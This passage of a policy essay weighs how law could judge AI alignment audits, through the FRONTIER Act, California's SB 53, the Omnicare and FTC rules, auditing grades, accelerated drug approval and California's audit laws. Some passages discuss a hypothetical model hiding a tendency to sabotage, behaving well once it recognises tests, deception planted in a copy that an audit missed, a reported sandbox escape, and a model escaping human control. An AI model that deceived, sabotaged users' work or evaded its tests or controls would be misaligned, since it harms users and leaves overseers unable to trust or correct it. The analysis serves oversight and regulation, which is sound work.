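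The FRONTIER Act would also change the rules for a case like the one in June. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, and a developer could sue over an order issued on that ground in any other way. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, might still be able to use export controls.

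Both are still proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees on July 23. Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the clause in its draft that overrides state laws, but it did not promise to change the test for blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, and its sponsors name California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts among the laws it would override. The bill came from a broader package that Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the best federal framework yet proposed. Bullock still judged the package worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

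Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were debating whether companies should have to demonstrate reasonable precautions. Under such a rule, officials could have asked for proof of care without first proving danger. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. Newsquawk (2026), citing the news outlet Punchbowl, attributes a delay in the Senate agreement to disagreements with Anthropic.

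### Evidence that only the developer has

Critics object that the government cannot prove danger when only the developer has access to the evidence. The old chemicals law created this problem. Before the EPA could require a company to test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it. To show either, the agency often needed the data it was trying to obtain.

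Supporters reply that the law can put the burden of production on the developer and leave the burden of persuasion with the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted a public report would have to send the Commerce Department the full text. A large developer would also have to summarise the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, and evaluators would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

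Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including losses of control that harmed nobody. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, though its author is not a lawyer. If that is right, Anthropic would have had to report the Fable 5.1 sandbox incident, which state law probably did not require. Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would separately require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

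If a developer refuses to hand something over, officials can subpoena it where the law allows. Subpoenas take time, as California found when it tried to get records from OpenAI, and there may be little time if a risk is imminent.

Reporting duties also work only if companies obey them. Since 1976, American chemical companies have had to tell the EPA when they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. The information included a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. An agency can punish a company for withholding information only after discovering the violation, which took nearly twenty years in that case.

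The reply works best for facts that someone at the company already knows. A subpoena for Anthropic's private risk report would have shown that the company thought it plausible that AI was already more than doubling its research speed. But a subpoena wouldn't reveal a hidden aim that the company itself hasn't found. If Harrow's model is concealing a tendency to sabotage, Harrow's complete files would contain only the same hedged audit. Even with full disclosure, the government would be as unsure as Harrow, so under this view the model would stay on sale.

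### When "insufficient information" is itself a finding

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2016, when it rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act. For chemicals already on the market, it removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. The agency still has to find an unreasonable risk before it restricts one of these chemicals. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies were still importing.

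New chemicals got a different rule. Previously, a company notified the EPA and could usually start production after 90 days if the agency did nothing. Now the agency must make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. It may find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it is not likely to, or that the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation". If the information is insufficient, the agency must prohibit or limit the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk until the company supplies what is missing. Under the old law, the agency could issue such an order only if it also found a possible risk or substantial exposure.

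An AI regulator with this power could find Harrow's audit insufficient without having to call the model safe or dangerous. The audit covered one kind of laboratory work, and the model recognised a third of the jobs as tests, so the regulator could limit sales to that kind of laboratory while Harrow did more testing. The government would still have to explain its finding and defend it in court, but a gap in the evidence would no longer automatically favour the developer.

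Reviews under the chemicals rule often run well past 90 days, and manufacturers complain about the delay. More importantly, nobody can yet name a study that would show whether a model is hiding its aims, whereas the EPA can usually name the study it wants because toxicologists know how to run it. A temporary restriction that applied until that question was answered could last indefinitely, and Harrow would be in much the same position as if it had to prove its model safe.

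## The view that law should judge the developer's conduct and statements

Some people argue that courts should not decide whether a model is safe, at least for now, because nobody can measure alignment well enough for a verdict. They think a judge can instead decide whether a company did what it promised and described the results truthfully. In Harrow's case, a court could use test logs, drafts, internal messages and staff testimony, which courts routinely weigh, to decide whether the company ran its 500 simulated laboratory jobs and whether its system card reported them fairly.

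Two publications from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research centre, set out much of the case. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than to models with particular properties. They call the nature of dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, "murky and contested". Researchers disagree about how to measure these properties and which ones would be alarming.

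A law that applied only once a developer had found such a property would also reward developers for not looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about which companies a law should cover, but it applies to penalties too. If a state could fine Harrow for what its audit found but not for skipping the audit, Harrow could avoid the risk of a fine by skipping it.

Some dangerous failures have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, hire a saboteur without checking, or secretly abolish an internal safeguard. No alignment audit would find these failures, but an investigator with access to the company's records might.

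Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI developers to banks, and contrast both with drug companies. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, whereas a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring. This only partly weakens the analogy with drug approval, because if Harrow's model has a hidden tendency to sabotage, that tendency will be present in every laboratory that uses the model, however well Harrow runs its business.

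They take no position on what duties the law should impose, and mention options ranging from disclosure to the close supervision that nuclear plants receive. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

The second publication, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends California's approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared for Governor Newsom, called that approach "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues say that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, lawmakers therefore trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, but give government bodies power to check what the companies say. The evidence would then inform later laws. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last, so they are not arguing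 that a company's compliance shows its model is safe.

### What SB 53 forbids a developer to say

SB 53's other duties mostly concern what a developer must publish and do. Its ban on false or misleading statements bears most directly on how a developer words a finding. Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, Harrow would break the ban if all of these were true:

1. Harrow made a statement about catastrophic risk from its models, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its own framework.
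2. The statement was false or misleading.
3. The error was material. The act does not define this, but courts usually ask whether a reasonable reader would probably have thought the point important.
4. Harrow did not speak in good faith, or the statement was not reasonable under the circumstances.

Under the fourth condition, Harrow needs both good faith and reasonableness to avoid liability. An executive who sincerely announces a result that nobody checked acts in good faith but not reasonably. According to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception by amendment. They also reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

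The ban isn't limited to official documents, so Harrow could break it in an interview or a blog post. The act also doesn't specify which reader a statement must not mislead. A hospital manager might find "we found no evidence" reassuring, though a specialist knows it is a modest claim. Because SB 53 is so new, a court would probably look to older law for help with such questions.

### When an honest opinion misleads

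The closest settled law comes from a dispute about Omnicare, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes. In a document for a public sale of its shares, Omnicare used the words "we believe" when it said that its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued the company under a securities statute that covers untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. The funds did not have to prove that Omnicare meant to deceive anyone.

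In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered untrue statements and omissions separately. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, held that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market, she has described her belief accurately even if a rival has just released a sharper one. She would be liable if she did not believe it, or if she supported it with a false statement of fact, such as that the company uses a patented technology when it does not.

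An honest opinion can still mislead by omission, because readers may make assumptions about how the speaker reached it. Kagan gave the example of a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Readers of a formal filing would expect the company to have made a meaningful legal inquiry. The same sentence could mislead if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, or if the company knew that the federal government disagreed.

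The U.S. Supreme Court also limited this rule so that a company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its stated opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company can leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later proves right. The Court expects readers to consider nearby hedges and the customs of the industry. Anyone who sues must identify particular facts that the company left out. The Court returned the case to the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had omitted such a fact, possibly a warning from one of its attorneys that a contract carried "a heightened risk".

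Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with Kagan about omissions. He argued that people who hear an expert's opinion assume the expert investigated as much as the expert thought necessary, not as much as a judge would require. His objection has some force for alignment audits, because auditors have no agreed standard for an adequate search. But SB 53's exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, which is closer to Kagan's position.

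*Omnicare* interprets federal securities law and would not bind a California court applying SB 53. But Kagan drew on the general law of misrepresentation, under which an opinion from someone with special knowledge can imply that the speaker knows facts that justify it. A developer has such knowledge about its own model.

Kagan also noted that a precise opinion implies more research than a vague one. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that somebody counted. Similarly, Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" could imply that it had measured the speedup. Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic could say that its best estimate supported the statement and that it did not have to publish every doubt. A critic could answer that Anthropic had left out the estimate itself, which matters more than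 one junior lawyer's opinion.

### The duty to have evidence first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a stricter rule for advertising. Under a policy it still applies (FTC, 1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim *before* making it. A company that lacks this basis breaks the law even if the claim later proves true.

A company that advertises a particular level of support, for example by writing "tests prove", must have at least that much evidence. If the advertisement doesn't state a level, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount that experts in the field think is reasonable. The FTC may look at later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, how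 good the original evidence was, or how broad an order should be, but the company cannot use later evidence to replace what it should have had when it made the claim.

Suppose Harrow advertised its model as free of deceptive behaviour, and only then commissioned an audit, which found none. The clean result might persuade the FTC not to sue, but Harrow would still have broken the law by making the claim before it had evidence.

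In litigation, courts have generally expected the advertiser to produce the evidence it relied on (the burden of production) and the FTC to prove that this evidence was inadequate (the burden of persuasion). This division works better for judging a developer's statements than for judging model safety itself, because the company necessarily knows what evidence it relied on.

The rule covers advertising, so it applies more clearly to a launch page or a sales brochure than to a system card. Experts who disagree about what a good alignment audit looks like will also disagree in court about how much evidence is reasonable. Still, the court's task is easier than deciding whether the model is safe, because it has to decide only whether the evidence supported a particular claim, and a modest claim needs less evidence.

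### "We found no evidence of deception"

Suppose Harrow's card says "we found no evidence of deception" in its chapter on catastrophic risk, so that SB 53 applies. Taken literally, this is a factual statement about a search, but readers would infer that the search had some chance of finding any deception that existed. Each of the following undisclosed facts would affect that inference differently.

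Harrow held only twelve short conversations with the model, much like the company that called its conduct lawful without asking a lawyer. Its statement that it found no evidence of deception is literally true but probably misleading, because readers of a formal safety document would expect a more serious search. Under the FTC's rule, twelve conversations would be a reasonable basis for a claim about those conversations and little else. Under SB 53, Harrow's sincerity would not be enough if no competent evaluator would have thought the search adequate. Harrow could fix the problem by writing "in twelve short conversations, we found no evidence of deception", which would be truthful even though the evidence is weak.

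**A known blind spot.** Harrow ran all 500 jobs. But a month earlier, its staff had trained a copy of the model to deceive users, and the same audit had missed the deception nine times out of ten. This is the worst of the three cases for Harrow, because the company knew that the audit would probably find nothing even if the model was deceptive. Harrow would also struggle to show that it had spoken in good faith.

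Harrow's lawyer might point to a general caveat elsewhere in the card, such as "no audit can exclude every behaviour". A court applying *Omnicare* would consider the caveat, but it covers only unknown failures, and Harrow had already measured this one. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security problems as a future risk when it had allegedly already discovered one. A court could treat Harrow's caveat the same way.

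Whether Harrow could leave out a dissenting evaluator's view depends on who disagreed and why. If one of seven evaluators thought the audit should have lasted longer, Harrow could probably leave that out, as in Kagan's example of the junior lawyer. If the dissenter was the only outside evaluator or the only specialist in deception, leaving out her view would look more like hiding a lawyer's contrary advice.

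She might instead have dissented because she thought the model was lying in three transcripts. Those transcripts are evidence of deception, even if her colleagues found them unconvincing. Harrow's sentence would then arguably be false, although "we found no convincing evidence" might be defensible. Harrow's best defence would be a record, made at the time, of why her colleagues disagreed with her.

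The attorney general would first have to learn about the omission. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they report a suspected violation, but that protection does not appear to cover evaluators who work for outside organisations.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Texas has already based a legal claim on a measured property of an AI product. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the company advertised rates of hallucinations (false and misleading outputs) under 0.001% for "critical" ones and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These limits are equal, so a reader would need definitions of "critical" and "severe" to tell the two measures apart.

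In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that an investigation had found Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. Under a settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company denied wrongdoing and said the settlement was not financial. It told HIPAA Journal that its stated rate was accurate, and that the agreement lasts five years but the state can end it after one.

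No court decided the true rate. The state's own finding was hedged. The settlement let both sides keep their positions but changed what the company could say in the future.

The required definitions matter a great deal. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions the company's announcement that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. A rate of severe errors below one per 100,000 summaries would mean fewer than 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, but a rate of one per 100,000 sentences could mean many times more.

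Investigators can check a hallucination rate by comparing summaries with patients' records. They have no comparable record of whether a model was being deceptive, so a similar case about alignment would be harder to prove. The remedy would still be useful, because Harrow could define what it counted as deception and say how many trials it ran, or have an outside auditor confirm that its evidence supported its claim.

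### Companies may write weak promises

A company that faces penalties for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise little. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues more broadly that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure alone is not enough, though they don't show how much worse things would have been without it.

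Checking compliance is another weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

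Supporters can reply that outsiders can at least see how weak a published promise is. A company that promises little also can't safely tell the public that it does much more, because the ban covers statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. This reply assumes outsiders can tell what a promise means, but in the first dispute under SB 53, OpenAI and its critics disagree about what OpenAI's promise means.

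A better reply is that a law about conduct does not have to let companies write all the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors for especially risky decisions. A legislature could also require Harrow to test for sabotage in every kind of laboratory where it plans to sell the model. A court would still judge only what Harrow did. But legislators would need to know which tests are worth requiring, and their list could quickly become outdated.

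Even strict conduct rules can allow a false pass. Harrow could run every required test, write "we found signs of deception and decided to release the model anyway", and comply with a law that judges only conduct and truthfulness. Customers might refuse to buy the model, but people harmed by someone else's use of it would have no such choice. Stopping that release would require a rule about acceptable risk, which again raises the question this view was meant to avoid.

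### Companies may say less

Fear of liability could also make safety reports vaguer or shorter. A comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Since the ban covers interviews and blog posts, a cautious legal department might well tell researchers to stop doing both.

Omnicare raised a similar concern, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it. Kagan wrote that companies have strong commercial reasons to promote what they sell, and that liability for false factual statements had not stopped them. A company could protect itself by explaining the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion was. Scalia doubted that ordinary hedges would be enough, and asked whether companies would have to write "in my highly tentative estimation".

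Kagan's answer works less well for alignment findings. Harrow has a commercial reason to publicise a clean result, but not to volunteer that its audit missed deception its own staff had planted. Companies are therefore most likely to leave out the unflattering details, which a regulator needs most. SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries, but these can be short. And if precise statements imply more research than vague ones, a nervous company has a reason to be vague.

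So far, there is little evidence for the fear that companies will go silent. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic still disclosed the Fable 5.1 sandbox incident and raised its own risk rating from "very low" to "low". But this is one company's behaviour, and outsiders cannot know what it or its competitors decided to leave out.

The main threat to candour is probably a later lawsuit by an injured customer, rather than the false-statement ban. The customer could cite Harrow's disclosure of the blind spot as proof that Harrow knew its audit was unreliable. Under SB 53, the disclosure would make Harrow safer, because the sentence about deception would no longer mislead. A legislature could stop customers from using such disclosures to prove fault, but this would take useful evidence away from people who had suffered real harm. American federal courts already accept a similar trade-off for repairs.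 An injured person generally cannot use a safety improvement that a company made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent.

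## The view that findings should be graded and approval conditional

Under each of the previous views, a court or regulator finds for one side. Others argue that audit findings come in degrees, so the law should allow several verdicts, each with a different consequence.

Supporters of this view mainly argue that a pass-or-fail verdict discards information. Suppose a regulator will approve a model only if it is 90% sure that the model does not tend to sabotage its users' work. If the regulator is 70% sure of Harrow's model and 20% sure of a rival's, both fail, and a laboratory that sees only the verdicts would think the models equally bad. Harrow also gains nothing by running enough more tests to reach 85%, although that would halve the remaining doubt. Harrow would have a reason to keep testing if the law let it sell to a few closely watched customers at 70% and to more customers at 85%.

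Grading might also make auditors more candid. An auditor who knows that a single reservation will keep a client's product off the market is under pressure not to report it. Grades would give lawyers more boundaries to argue about, but less would depend on each one.

### The financial auditor's four opinions

Financial auditors have graded their conclusions for decades. Under the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries have adopted, an auditor gives one of four opinions on a company's accounts. American standards use the same four.

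A clean, or "unmodified", opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. If the auditor cannot give one, the alternative under standard 705 depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means that it affects the accounts as a whole. If the problem is material but confined to particular items, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair "except for" those items. If an error is pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion that the accounts are not fair. If the auditor lacks evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion.

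The auditor judges whether the company's description of itself is accurate. A firm that is losing money can get a clean opinion if its accounts show the losses correctly. Likewise, a clean opinion on a system card that admitted frequent sabotage would mean only that the admission was accurate. A law that attached consequences to audit opinions would therefore have to specify the claim that developers make. The table is based on the assumption that Harrow must claim that its model does not tend to sabotage work in the kinds of laboratory where Harrow plans to sell it.

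| Opinion | Matching alignment finding | What the law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Auditors tested every kind of laboratory, using methods that usually catch planted sabotage, and found none | Allow general sale, with a new audit after each major change |
| Qualified | The same, except that auditors tested only one kind of laboratory, or found sabotage in one narrow task | Allow sale for the uses outside the exception |
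| Adverse | The model sabotaged work in several unrelated tests | Forbid sale until Harrow has retrained the model and a new audit supports the claim |
| Disclaimer | The model recognised so many tests that the results show little, or Harrow withheld essential records | Forbid general sale, but order better access or allow a small supervised trial |

Apollo's decision not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 would count as a disclaimer. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the same model is harder to classify, because METR accepted a conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

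Harrow's audit would be hard to grade under this scheme. The auditors tested only one kind of laboratory work, and a limited gap like that calls for a qualified opinion. But if the jobs that the model seemed to recognise as tests were also the ones that gave it a real incentive to cheat, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. The auditor would have to decide whether they were, so the scheme would move the hardest judgment in the case from the judge to the auditor.

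A graded system can also become pass-or-fail in practice if those who rely on the grades accept only the highest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally accepts only clean audit opinions on the annual accounts of listed companies, so for those companies the other three kinds of opinion all amount to a fail. A hospital group or an insurer that insisted on a clean opinion before buying a model would have the same effect, whatever the legislature intended.

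### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors separately grade how much work supports a conclusion. A full audit provides reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states that "in our opinion" the accounts are fair. A limited review involves less work and provides limited assurance. Auditors mostly question managers and check whether the figures make sense together, then report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. In a full audit they also test the underlying records and may, for example, ask banks to confirm balances.

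International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 extends the two levels of assurance to subjects other than past accounts, and an AI audit could follow it. Under that standard, even limited assurance requires the auditor to do enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential.

"We found no evidence of sabotage" is usually weaker than limited assurance, despite the similar wording, because auditors have not agreed how much searching a developer must do before writing it. METR's lightweight review of Anthropic's misalignment section came closer to limited assurance because METR stated what it had read and what it had not checked.

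A law would have to specify what the assurance covers as well as its level. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, and their conclusions go out of date fastest as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap, and their conclusions last. Nobody could honestly give reasonable assurance today that a frontier model has no hidden aims. If the law required only "reasonable assurance", without saying of what, Harrow would have a strong incentive to buy it for its committee structure, which an ordinary audit firm could examine in a few weeks.

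Legislators have dealt with immature methods before by starting with a lower level of assurance. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required limited assurance for companies' sustainability reports and provided for a later move to reasonable assurance. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the second step, so a standard meant to be provisional may turn out to be permanent.

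### The four levels in "Frontier AI Auditing"

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for grading AI audits. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. The contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, although most contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

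AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.

AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's November assessment of Anthropic probably had some of these features, though it covered only the pace of research.

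At the two higher levels, auditors would make still fewer assumptions and examine all relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company.

An auditor might need evidence from the model's internal activity, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company divides its computing power. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more of this access at higher levels. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing models and the software around them. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts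 automatically.

Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits. For AAL-4, an auditor would have to rule out deception by Harrow. To do that without endangering Harrow's secrets, it would have to know that the records were complete, that nobody had edited the logs, and that Harrow was not training another model elsewhere. One suggestion is to have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over, but the auditor would then have to trust that system.

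The assurance levels mainly measure protection against a dishonest company. Deeper access also helps against a dishonest model because it lets auditors study the model's internal activity. But auditors should not replace a disclaimer about hidden aims with a clean opinion just because the assurance level is high.

### Accelerated drug approval

Drug regulators have more than thirty years' experience of approving drugs before the proof of benefit is complete. In 1992, when patients with AIDS were pressing for faster access to treatment, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious conditions. A company can obtain it by showing that a drug has an effect, such as shrinking tumours, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The FDA generally requires the company to confirm the benefit in further trials, and can withdraw approval if the trials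 fail or the company does not pursue them diligently.

Evidence due after approval has often arrived late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 278 drug applications that the FDA had granted accelerated approval since 1992. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

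It has also often failed to show whether patients live longer or better, which is what they would most want to know. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials showed such a benefit in 20 of the 46. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often based on another indirect measure. Ten were withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of more than six years.

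Withdrawing an approval can be slow even after a drug clearly fails its confirmatory trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results from a large confirmatory trial in 2019 showed that the drug did not work. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020 and completed it in 2023, so doctors could still prescribe the drug for about four years after the failed trial. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require companies to start a confirmatory trial before approval.

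Ten withdrawals out of 46 can count in favour of the FDA's scheme, since it gave patients early access to the other drugs and removed some that failed. But the record gives an AI regulator good reason to decide in advance what happens if the proof does not arrive.

### A conditional release for Harrow's model

A permit for Harrow could work like this:

1. Harrow may sell to ten laboratories that do the kind of work the auditors tested, and it must keep the model on its own servers.
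2. Staff at each laboratory repeat one in twenty of the model's analyses by hand, chosen at random, and report any difference they cannot explain.
3. Within six months, Harrow submits those results and an audit covering other kinds of laboratory.
4. The permit lapses on a fixed date unless the regulator renews or widens it.

The fourth condition corrects the main weakness of drug law, which is that an approval continues until the agency ends it. It also reverses the default in the FRONTIER Act, under which the government's restriction lapses unless renewed. Harrow gets the benefit of the doubt for the first six months, after which it bears the burden of persuasion.

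Real use can supply evidence that no simulation provides. The model may suspect that a job is simulated, but these jobs are real, and it would not know which analyses staff would repeat. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after release. They would treat auditing as a statistical problem, with auditors continually estimating the risk that a system in use is breaking a stated limit.

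Someone has to state the limit first, however. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores satisfied a different definition of fairness, and each side could support its case from the same data. Harrow and its regulator could likewise disagree about whether a wrong measurement was sabotage or an ordinary mistake, so the permit should set a limit on unexplained errors of any kind.

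Other problems are harder to solve through the permit's wording. A model with a hidden aim might behave well throughout the six months if it could tell that it was being tested. Withdrawing the permit works only while Harrow controls the model, so a regulator could not sensibly give a conditional permit to a developer that planned to publish the model's files. The evidence may also arrive after the model has been replaced. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days. If Harrow had switched to a new model by the time it reported, the regulator would have to decide how much of the evidence still applied.

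Limiting the number of customers also reduces some risks more than others. If the model ruins experiments, ten laboratories will lose far less than a thousand would. But a model capable of escaping human control might do so from a single laboratory, or from Harrow's own offices. Conditional approval is therefore best suited to harm that is serious but recoverable.

### California's two audit laws

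Governor Newsom signed two audit bills on September 9, 2026, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both. Neither creates a graded system, though an earlier version of one came close.

The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An alignment audit would probably qualify only if some legal duty depended on it, for example because Harrow had promised the audit in its safety framework.

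The auditor's report must include:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results and the documents that support them;
- suitable remedies for each deficiency;
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covered them;
- the limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed statement that the audit complied with the act.

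The duty to list limitations is useful, because it would force Harrow's auditor to disclose that the model recognised a third of the jobs. But the act does not require an opinion in any set form or at any level of assurance, and it attaches no consequence to a serious gap. The auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the company.

Licensed accountants may follow their profession's attestation standards instead, provided they cover the same subjects. Those standards do distinguish a positive opinion from limited assurance. They also allow an accountant to carry out agreed procedures and report the findings without giving an opinion. So an accounting firm will often state an opinion or a limited conclusion, but a specialist in deceptive models does not have to, despite being better placed to form one.

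The second law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the same agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and the law does not prescribe an auditor's conclusions. If someone sues over harm, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

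Earlier drafts went further, and one covered both audits of whether a model complied with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly. That would have given California two grades of audit, aimed at the model itself. The software trade association BSA welcomed the August 24 amendments that removed the state's duty to develop minimum and advanced standards, but still considered the remaining framework premature. BSA has a point that a state cannot easily write standards for methods that researchers are still inventing, but without standards a designated auditor's conclusions will be hard to compare with other auditors'.

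### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

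Each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The White House said the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

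The auditor's task is "to monitor model safety". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments also don't cover the form of the auditor's opinion or its level of assurance. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

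### Companies choose and pay their auditors

A graded system gives auditors considerable power, and critics object that companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Both California laws permit this. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether a verification organisation refuses fees that depend on the result, but Harrow could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them only during the audit.

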